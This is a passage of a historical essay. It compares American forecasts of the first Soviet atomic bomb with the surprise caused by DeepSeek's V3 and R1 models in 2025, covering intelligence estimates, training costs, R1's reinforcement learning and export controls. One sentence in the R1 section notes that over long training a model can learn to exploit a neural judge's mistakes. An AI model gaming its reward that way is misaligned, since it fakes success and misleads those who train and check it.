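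### Expecting the Soviets to do it the American way

Groves got much of his confidence from the companies that had built his factories. Houghton (2014), in the archival documents column *(W)Archives*, recounts that Groves telephoned G. W. Read, a senior official at the chemical company DuPont, in May 1945 to ask how long the Soviets would need to copy the Hanford plutonium plant. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read said the workers there had let the machinery "pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a Hanford, even with the blueprints.

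The industrialists who met the Interim Committee on 1 June were more specific. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through millions of fine barriers. George Bucher of Westinghouse said an electromagnetic enrichment plant would take at least three years to reach full operation if the Soviets had German help. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, estimated "at least four or five years" for a plant like Hanford, assuming the Soviets already had the basic plans.

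Carpenter's estimate was good. Counted from June 1945, it put a Soviet Hanford in mid-1949 or mid-1950. It was also the only one of the three that applied to the first Soviet bomb, which needed no enriched uranium. Ord notes that enrichment, by far the more expensive of the two American routes, had also produced fewer bombs. Groves kept assuming that the Soviets would have to copy the whole Manhattan Project. As late as June 1948, he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent them all its blueprints in 1945.

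Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival will do something the way one would. Contempt for the Soviets made it worse. Houghton writes that when Truman heard about the Soviet test, he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it.

The contempt had little basis in physics. Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, later went through Soviet journals that the Library of Congress already held. Time magazine reported their finding that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any in the world. Two young Soviet physicists, working in the Moscow subway to avoid interference from cosmic rays, had been the first to prove that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Holloway, in remarks published by the Nuclear Museum, describes an unpublished Soviet calculation from before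 the German invasion in June 1941 that put the critical mass for a bomb at 10 kilograms, which was small enough to make a bomb practical. The invasion stopped the work until 1943.

Until the end of the war, the Soviet bomb effort was small and confined to laboratories, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 by Ord's count. Soviet physics was well ahead of what the Americans assumed, but in 1945 the Soviets still had to build almost the entire industry needed to make a bomb. Ruggles and Kramish therefore go too far in concluding that Americans should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviet bomb took so long.

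The Soviets could build the bomb quickly because Stalin was prepared to sacrifice other things for it. He took heavy industry from occupied countries and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. Gordin argues that Groves had judged the Soviet economy fairly for normal circumstances, but that circumstances under Stalin were not normal. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004), a review of a Russian history of the programme, notes that the hurry damaged the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health and safety. An American manager estimating how long a plant would take would naturally have assumed that he had to protect his workers' lives.

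### Why people with more secret information forecast later dates

Secret information pushed forecasts later because most of it concerned American difficulties and American advantages. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the plants and about the Trust's hold on uranium, which the government kept highly secret. Both suggested a long monopoly. Many of the physicists who gave earlier dates did not know about the Trust, but they had met Soviet physicists before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos.

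The facts that pointed to an early bomb were also secret, but most were Soviet secrets. They included the uranium deposits in the Urals, the reactor that started at Christmas 1946, and the extent of the spying. Groves knew something about Soviet espionage, more than other American forecasters did, but Gordin finds no sign that he took it into account. Someone who had learned only the American secrets would reasonably have made their forecast later and become more confident in it.

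Some historians blame how the government organised its intelligence work. Houghton argues in his dissertation that Washington broke up the capable organisation Groves had used against Germany and was slow to rebuild it. Gallagher and Rovner, reviewing his later book in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, put more weight on the exclusion of outside scientists after the war. Either problem could have made the estimates worse, but ORE's analysts were themselves scientists and engineers. Compton and Oppenheimer, who knew more physics than almost anyone in government, also expected the Soviet bomb later than it came.

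### The shortage was real

The analysts were right that a shortage of uranium was holding the Soviets back. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, a graphite reactor would have required much more uranium than Soviet scientists could obtain during the war. If captured German uranium really brought the first plutonium reactor forward by a year, the shortage must have been delaying them. Gordin also considers the lack of uranium, the run-down state of heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians to be the main things that slowed the Soviet project, and Groves had correctly identified these obstacles. The physicists gave more accurate dates partly because they paid less attention to the obstacles, which is not a reliable way to make estimates.

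The analysts overestimated the Soviet uranium shortage and were slow to correct the mistake. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought, but it did not change its estimated date for the first bomb. A year later, the State Department's covering note put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, about four-fifths of it from outside the Soviet Union, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The note forecast that the Saxon deposits would run out within about a year and that the mines then in use would yield a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957, roughly the sum of the stocks and reserves in the June 1947 estimate. The American estimate of how much uranium the Soviets could ever get from known sources had barely changed in two years, even though they had opened up a large supply of ore in occupied territory.

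According to the same note, military planners wanted to be on the safe side, so the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. The estimate still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviets tested their bomb in August 1949, eight weeks after the estimate.

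## What did the early end of the monopoly change?

The early end of the monopoly changed American policy long before it changed the military balance. Within eight months of the Soviet test, President Truman had publicly committed the country to work on a hydrogen bomb, and his advisers had asked him for much larger armed forces. The Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951. Some of the American response had begun before the test, and much of the money for it came only after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950.

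### What the United States had staked on the monopoly

American war plans opened with atomic bombing of the Soviet Union. Officers who assessed the planned attack thought it would damage Soviet industry, disrupt supply and leave Soviet forces short of aircraft once their initial stocks ran out. For the first half of the monopoly, the United States could hardly have carried out such an attack. In early 1947 it probably had enough parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. It had ended the war with 46 B-29 bombers adapted to carry atomic weapons, and perhaps only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. By CNDP's count, the stockpile reached 100 bombs in 1948.

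The bomb also seemed to save money. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum to Truman, Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lilienthal (1949) complained of a widespread belief that the stockpile was "a relatively cheap and easy solution" to the problem of military security. He thought the belief had already harmed the country.

Even the bomb programme faced a tight budget in July 1949. The armed services were about to ask for new plants to make bomb material, which would cost at least $300 million, plus about $60 million a year to run. They wanted the larger programme to meet its goals by 1 January 1956. In *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence whether the country needed the expansion, and what would happen if he paid for it by cutting other defence spending.

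### How the Air Force found the test

The Soviet leaders intended to keep their test secret, so the Americans had to find out for themselves that their monopoly was over. Burr traces the detection system to September 1947, when General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detection. An interim network was not running routinely until the spring of 1949.

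The first evidence of the Soviet test was weak. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes a filter paper that an aircraft exposed for three hours on 3 September, at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka Peninsula. Its radioactivity barely exceeded the threshold for an alert. A second filter from the same flight gave a much higher count, and a sample from another mission gave a count twenty times that of the first filter. Early on 7 September, chemists found isotopes that only nuclear fission could have produced, but a reactor accident might have released them.

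More samples settled the question. Fission products decay at different known rates, so chemists can calculate from their proportions when the fission took place. Hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere matched in composition and age, which pointed to one large fission reaction. The Navy found more debris in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. The Air Force's analysts concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August.

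William Webster, who handled atomic matters for Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, worried that people who had expected a longer monopoly would refuse to believe such indirect evidence, so he proposed a review by eminent scientists. Vannevar Bush chaired the panel and Robert Oppenheimer drafted its conclusion, so it included one of the best forecasters of the Soviet bomb and one of the worst. On 19 September the members unanimously found the evidence consistent with an atomic explosion on 29 August.

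Webster was right to worry, because when he told Johnson that 95 percent of the experts accepted the evidence, Johnson sided with the other 5 percent. Truman still had doubts on 20 September, and he also wanted to delay the announcement because Britain had just devalued the pound. Hewlett and Duncan suggest that he announced an atomic "explosion" rather than a bomb partly because he remained unsure.

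### "I don't think we were taken by surprise"

On 20 September, the day after the panel met, ORE's analysts issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to their distance from scientific intelligence work. But according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019), their own director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had already told Truman on 9 September that his first hypothesis for the radioactivity was an atomic explosion in Asia.

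Hillenkoetter defended the agency before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October, saying that its error was only "a few months" and that he did not think it had been taken by surprise. Senator McMahon then read out the CIA's most probable date, mid-1953, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter was measuring from mid-1950, the CIA's earliest date. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), dated 25 October, also compared the explosion with mid-1950 and left out mid-1953.

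Other officials now overestimated Soviet capabilities. In early October, Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States and fly home. Burr writes that this estimate had little to do with the actual state of the Soviet programme. *CIA’s 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet’s First Nuclear Test* (Lobner, 2016) dates the next two Soviet tests to September and October 1951.

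### Which decisions did the test cause?

Plans to expand bomb production predated the test. Truman had ordered a study in July, and by 14 September the officials' staffs had drafted a report in favour. Only the Defense Department had judged that more bombs would serve national security, and neither the State Department nor the Atomic Energy Commission had seen the evidence for it. On 20 October Truman said he would ask Congress for the money. *U.S. Move To Expand Atomic Energy Facilities* (1949), in the Chronicle of Levin, New Zealand, reported him saying that the Soviet bomb had not influenced him. That is hard to believe, because the test had given supporters of the expansion what Hewlett and Duncan call an "impressive new argument", and it probably made approval easier.

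The biggest increases came during the Korean War. In October 1950 Truman approved a new enrichment complex and three more reactors for $1.4 billion, about what all the Manhattan Project's facilities had cost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later asked for 50 percent more plutonium and 150 percent more enriched uranium on top of that, according to the State Department's published record of a meeting with Truman.

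The Soviet test had a clearer effect on the hydrogen bomb. In this weapon, an atomic bomb heats forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, releasing far more energy than fission alone. American physicists had been studying the idea for years, but Truman apparently first heard of it in early October 1949, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. By then, McMahon and the physicist Edward Teller were pressing for a crash programme.

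The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman not to develop it at that time. Lilienthal argued that ordinary atomic bombs were enough to deter the Soviets, and that building a weapon with no peaceful use would persuade much of the world that the United States had given up on peace. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling such weapons, and to develop the bomb if that failed. Dean wrote that renouncing it publicly could give the Soviets a monopoly.

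All five commissioners accepted that the United States would need at least three years to develop a hydrogen bomb and that the Soviets could probably do it in about the same time, so neither side of the debate was counting on a long lead. They disagreed about whether falling behind would matter. Smyth doubted that the hydrogen bomb would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviets had one, while Dean thought it might be decisive in a war.

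On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). The word made the decision sound smaller than it was, though nobody yet knew how to build the weapon. Britain announced Klaus Fuchs's confession a few days later, so public alarm about spies does not explain the decision. Without the Soviet test, Truman would probably have faced the question later and under less pressure.

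On the same day, Truman ordered a review of national strategy in light of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, went to him in April 1950. *NSC 68* warned that within four or five years the Soviets would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack, and it called for much larger air, ground and sea forces as well as more atomic weapons.

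Truman's order ties this review directly to the Soviet bomb, but there were other reasons for alarm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* lists the communist victory in China alongside the bomb, and Truman was already worried by the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The same article quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson as saying that NSC-68 was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. NSC-68 did not bring funding immediately. Truman approved a four-year military build-up on 14 December 1950, almost six months into the Korean War.

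Burr argues that the bomb also emboldened Stalin to support the invasion of South Korea. If so, even the wartime spending resulted partly from the test. Burr relies on the historian Evgueni Bajanov, who wrote that Stalin had become more confident of "the Communist bloc's strength". But China joined that bloc within weeks of the test, so the remark does not show how much the bomb contributed.

The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* (ORE 91-49, 6 April 1950) reported no apparent change in Soviet policy and predicted none before the end of the year. North Korea invaded South Korea eleven weeks later. The intelligence offices of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented from the estimate, and they also disagreed with one another.

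ORE 91-49 also forecast a much larger Soviet stockpile than the CIA had forecast in July 1948. It projected 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 at some point between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. American planners thought that 200 bombs, if they reached their targets, might knock the United States out of a war. A CIA table in the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68* lists 200 bombs for mid-1954, the early end of the range in ORE 91-49. NSC-68 used 1954 as its date of greatest danger.

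### The hydrogen bomb: a lead of 9 months or 37

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952, almost exactly three years after the Commission advised Truman that three years was the minimum. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953. The Wilson Center writes that the timing shocked the United States and quotes CIA historians, who called the interval "a scant nine months".

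Whether the lead was that short depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain the two designs in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. Mike was a two-stage device, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compressed a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Designers could make such a weapon almost as powerful as they liked. In the Soviet device, the Sloika or "layer cake", chemical explosives squeezed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a core. The design was hard to scale up because the explosives could not compress a much larger mass well enough. The Soviets first tested a two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, and the Department of Energy's *RDS-37, first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, November 22, 1955* describes that as their first hydrogen bomb test.

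| Stated capability | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a large thermonuclear device | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Test of a two-stage device | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Test of a thermonuclear bomb that an aircraft could carry | after August 1953 | 12 August 1953 | none; the Soviets were first |

The last row is possible because Mike weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. The Sloika weighed about 4.5 tons and exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT, some 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. A weapons designer has good reason to use the second row, since the two-stage design became the basis of later arsenals, but the first and third rows matter more to someone planning the defence of a city.

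American officials also had political reasons to prefer one answer about whether the Sloika counted as a hydrogen bomb. Teller blamed Oppenheimer and others for delaying the American hydrogen bomb and wasting a possible lead, and an early Soviet success supported his charge. If the Sloika did not count, the delay had done less harm. Wellerstein and Geist argue that these interests help explain why Americans dismissed the Sloika so quickly, although they accept that it was far less efficient than a two-stage bomb.

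The CIA had been more careful this time. In an estimate apparently written before the Soviet test, its analysts admitted they had no direct evidence of how large the American lead was. They thought a Soviet test was possible by mid-1954 and advised that it would be "unsafe to assume" the Soviets would not have a workable weapon by mid-1955. This gave planners a date to prepare for, though the CIA did not claim to know the most likely one.

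### What depended on the expected date

The harm from losing a monopoly early depends on what people had planned around the expected date. Some American plans failed at once. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. Smyth told Truman in November 1949 that the Soviet success had made the plan obsolete.

The early end of the monopoly affected the war plans much less. American bombers could still attack the Soviet Union, and the Soviets could not yet respond on a comparable scale. In ORE 91-49, the CIA estimated that the Soviets would begin to be able to cripple the United States shortly after January 1951, but this date was theoretical and based on the number of bombs.

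The bomb-production programme fell between these cases. In July 1948, the CIA forecast that if the Soviet Union built its first bomb in mid-1953, it would have at most 20 bombs in 1955. Under that forecast, the programme's target date of January 1956 would have seemed early enough. Under the forecast of April 1950, the Soviets would have 200 bombs before the programme met its goals.

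## How surprising were DeepSeek's models in January 2025?

DeepSeek's models were a large surprise to anyone who thought the United States led China by two years. V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and came out seven and a half months after it. R1 roughly matched versions of OpenAI's o1 that had come out between five weeks and about four months earlier. People who had followed Chinese AI companies closely had less reason to be surprised. Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from a misreading of what DeepSeek said it had spent.

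### What people expected before R1

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that the United States was two to three years ahead of China in AI, but later lowered that estimate. In *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, an interview for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, Goodrich (2025) said Americans had thought they had a two-year lead, but that it now looked more like three to six months. Because he named nobody who had held this belief and was speaking on 12 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release, his remark is better evidence of how surprised people felt than of what they had predicted.

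Other accounts of the old belief give no number. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan writes that conventional wisdom gave the United States a "decisive advantage" in the best language models. People believed this partly because American companies could afford far more computing power.

Some observers had seen the gap narrowing. Gordon (2025) writes in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley’s AI lead* that few long-term observers of China's economy were surprised. In the same article, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, dates the change to the autumn of 2024, when Chinese companies were getting better at training smaller models efficiently. But he said this in March 2025, and he admitted that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong".

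Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at the software company GitHub, has a better claim to have noticed in time. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview from shortly after R1's release, he says he wrote about the company just after New Year, when he read its V3 paper. There were earlier signs too. DeepSeek's previous model, V2, had started a price war among Chinese AI companies in mid-2024, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, a Stanford University commentary. Alibaba's Qwen team had also released an open reasoning model before the end of that year.

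### How DeepSeek built V3

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A conventional language model uses all of its parameters for every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5 percent, for each token.

Most layers of such a model contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert, and only the highest-scoring ones run, along with one or more that always run. If the router keeps selecting the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse.

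DeepSeek's engineers mostly avoided the penalty by adding an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, they lowered the bonus for any expert that had received too many tokens and raised it for any that had received too few. The bonus affected which experts the router picked, but not how much weight their output carried.

The engineers also did much of the arithmetic in a compact 8-bit format and arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while data moved between them. This overlap was especially useful because they used Nvidia's H800, a slowed-down version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

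Few of these ideas were new. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, point out that Google had built a mixture-of-experts translation system in 2020. DeepSeek had published its own version of the design in January 2024. Mercer and colleagues conclude that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough", though they admit this is easier to see in hindsight.

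The famous cost figure comes from a short calculation in DeepSeek's report:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, to make it a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

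The main training took less than two months on 2,048 chips. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is what someone would have paid to rent the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek said in the report that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the later work that turned V3's base model into R1.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek made R1 with reinforcement learning, an old method in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to a language model without first showing the model worked examples of good reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero.

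DeepSeek's researchers trained the model on problems whose answers a computer could check. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran its code against a set of tests. The researchers rewarded correct answers, and also rewarded answers that kept the reasoning separate from the final answer. They decided against using another neural network as the judge because, over long training, a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems.

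For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and the algorithm compared every answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be ones it solves only some of the time. Comparing answers within a group also saved computing power, because the usual method trains a second model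 of similar size to predict the rewards.

Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero wrote longer and longer chains of reasoning and began to check its own work. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when it answered each question 64 times and only its most common answer counted. A later version of the paper gives the single-answer score as 77.9 percent.

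The voting result was one question better than that of an early version of o1, which had scored 83.3 percent in the same way. The 2024 AIME had 30 questions, so the difference was 26 correct answers against 25.

R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed languages and its reasoning was difficult to read. To make R1, the researchers went back to V3's base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. They then trained it on about 800,000 more and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME.

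### How investors and politicians reacted

Nvidia's shares fell by 17 or 18 percent on 27 January, depending on the account, and the company lost $589 billion in market value. The shares rose by about 9 percent the next day, as Mok notes, which recovered a little over 40 percent of the loss. According to Goodrich, Microsoft and Meta then said they would not cut spending on computing infrastructure.

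The fall in Nvidia's shares is a poor measure of how far Americans had misjudged their lead. In his RUSI commentary, Roberts says investors panicked because they had not expected competitive models to need so little computing power, or Chinese competition to be so strong. Only the second surprise concerns the American lead. Investors would also have wondered how many chips Nvidia could sell if an American company had announced the same savings.

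Investors were also slow to react to the $5.576 million figure, which DeepSeek had published with V3.

President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" and also a positive development, because companies might now get the same results for less money. Mok describes the political response as subdued, but *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, urged the new administration to finalise tighter limits on chip exports that its predecessor had proposed on 13 January.

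R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, and some Americans suspected this was deliberate. FDD's brief calls the timing "a calculated move", and Atalan thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated R1 with other Chinese releases that month. Xu found this hard to believe in the ChinaTalk interview. DeepSeek had released V3 the day after Christmas and R1 when Americans were focused on Trump, and a company that wanted publicity in the West would be unlikely to have picked either date.

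### Were the models better than expected?

A belief in a two-year lead can be tested if it refers to the release dates of comparable models. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so with a two-year lead, a Chinese company should have matched it in about May 2026. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, more than 16 months before then, and claimed that it performed comparably to GPT-4o.

R1's capability lag was shorter, though its length depends on which version of o1 one uses:

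| Test | o1, September 2024 version | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,843 | 2,029 |

DeepSeek's R1 came out a little over four months after the 12 September version of OpenAI's o1 and did better on four of the five tests. DeepSeek claimed only rough equality with the 17 December version on reasoning tasks, and slightly lower scores on tests of knowledge. If that counts as a match, the lag was five weeks.

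These are DeepSeek's own results, and they mostly cover skills that reinforcement learning had directly trained. Guo and colleagues admit that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because slow tests had kept them from doing much reinforcement learning on such tasks. They also left mathematical proofs out of the training because a program could not easily check them. OpenAI's lead may also have been longer than the release dates suggest.

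A second Chinese company also came close to o1 in mathematics, so R1 was not a fluke. Mercer and colleagues note that Moonshot AI released a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and reported 77.5 percent on the AIME. Americans would still have had to explain that model if DeepSeek had never existed.

A two-year estimate was therefore too long by a factor of about three for V3 and more for R1. The CIA's mid-1953 date had overestimated the whole length of the atomic monopoly by a factor of about two. Measured in months, though, the error for V3 was about a third as large as the CIA's. The comparison is loose because the CIA named an event and a date, while people who spoke of a two-year lead in AI rarely said what China would be able to do at the end of it.

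### Were the models cheaper than expected?

V3 was cheap, but how cheap depends on the comparison. The table below compares DeepSeek's $5.576 million with four estimates for American or other Western models. The first comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a reader discussion of his essay on DeepSeek, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. The table lists this as $20 million to $40 million.

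| Model in the comparison | Source | Estimated training cost | Multiple of V3's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei | $20 million to $40 million | 4 to 7 |
| GPT-4o | RUSI | $78 million | 14 |
| "Other comparable models" | Mercer and colleagues | about $280 million, implied by their ratio | 50 |
| "Similar Western models" | FDD | nearly $1 billion | almost 180 |

The first two rows are the most useful because they name the models, and DeepSeek claimed that V3 matched both. They suggest that DeepSeek trained V3 for between a fourth and a fourteenth of what the Americans had paid. That is a considerable saving, but much smaller than many people believed in January 2025, when they got the impression that a Chinese company had done for $6 million what cost Americans billions. That impression depends on comparing the cost of a single training run with everything an American company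 spends on chips and data centres.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what its whole programme cost. Goodrich cites estimates of about $100 million, including engineering and other accumulated costs, while Mok cites experts who told Reuters that the chips for earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion. Mok's own hardware figures are inconsistent. He prices 10,000 older A100 chips at almost $80 million, or almost $8,000 each, but 50,000 newer H800s at only $50 million, or $1,000 each. If DeepSeek did have 50,000 H800s, they would have cost almost $400 million at the A100's price.

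Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it left out the cost of research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The criticism was unfair to DeepSeek's engineers, who had given the full calculation and said what it excluded. Commentators who repeated the total without mentioning the exclusions did more to mislead people.

The cheap final run still affects how long a lead lasts, because a follower that needs fewer chips to reach a given level can get there sooner, and more followers can afford to try. But a newcomer could not have matched GPT-4o for the $6 million that the final run cost, because it would first have needed the years of experiments from which DeepSeek learned how to do it.

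### Was the openness a surprise?

DeepSeek's decision to publish its models should have surprised few people who knew the company. Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral were already releasing open-weight models, and DeepSeek had done so before. Xu thought DeepSeek could afford to give its work away because a hedge fund paid for it and it faced no pressure to earn money from its models. He also said Chinese engineers took strong pride in writing open software that Western companies would use.

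It was much more unusual for an open-weight model to come so close to the best closed ones. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but anyone could read R1's, and DeepSeek explained how it had trained the model. Other researchers could use the method almost immediately. On 25 January, five days after R1's release, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported trying a similar approach on a small open model, using only 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7 to 33.3 percent, still well below R1's.

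DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models that other companies had published. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, close to the score of the September version of o1. A group with modest hardware could now start from a model at that level.

DeepSeek's openness helped American companies too. Goodrich argued that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could apply DeepSeek's efficient methods on a much larger scale, which might increase their advantage. So openness made it easier for everyone to reach the level of early 2025, but not obviously easier for China to take the lead. By contrast, the Soviet Union told nobody how it built Joe-1, and in 1949 Americans had to work out from radioactive dust that the device used plutonium.

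### Had export controls failed?

The case that the export controls had failed was that Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China from October 2022, yet a little over two years later a Chinese company came close to the best American models. Atalan wrote that R1 appeared "contrary to what export controls promised". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, arguing that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with less.

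R1 is weak evidence for either claim. Nvidia had designed the H800 chip to comply with the first US export limits, so DeepSeek could still buy it legally until October 2023. Goodrich thought that if Washington had restricted sales of the H800 sooner, DeepSeek might have had to use its older A100s, and training R1 would have taken longer.

The claim that scarcity drove the innovation has some support, since DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into moving data efficiently between slowed-down chips. But mixture-of-experts models existed before the export controls, and any company that pays for its own chips has a reason to use fewer of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. Mok reports that the company estimated its disadvantage in computing power at a factor of four.

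R1 should therefore have been a surprise about export controls only to people who expected the 2022 rules to hold China back within about two years. CIA analysts made a similar assumption in March 1948, when they counted on Western trade restrictions to slow the Soviet bomb.

### Was DeepSeek on trend?

On 29 January, nine days after R1's release, Amodei (2025) accepted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had come close to the best American models in some respects, and at lower cost, but he thought that many people greatly overstated the threat to American leadership. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his estimate that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones "7-10 months older". Later in 2025, Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, told the House Science Committee that DeepSeek's models were about eight months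 behind.

Both estimates fit the seven and a half months between GPT-4o and V3, but both came after the event. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, because his company competes with DeepSeek and he had publicly called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier. His case for the controls would have been weaker if DeepSeek had shown that chips no longer mattered much.

Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was on trend was mainly about cost. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes him explaining that researchers constantly find ways, large and small, to make models more effective or cheaper to run. A company that trains a model several months after its rivals can use what others have learned since, so it should expect to pay less for the same ability. McKay, in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*, reports that Amodei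 saw DeepSeek's savings as part of this established pattern. The pattern could plausibly explain a fourfold to fourteenfold saving, but not a 180-fold one.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 exposed a wide gap between American and Chinese models. The Chinese models that followed were generally worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese, according to Gordon. By Ding's account, the gap was visibly closing in the autumn of 2024. If it had been shrinking for some time, a lag of about eight months that December was to be expected. A two-year lead might have been a reasonable estimate in 2023, but it was out of date by the end of 2024.

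So V3 could have been on trend and still have exposed a false belief about the American lead. The Soviet bomb was similar. The Soviets built it almost as fast as the Americans had built theirs, but it surprised the CIA, which had misdated the first Soviet reactor.

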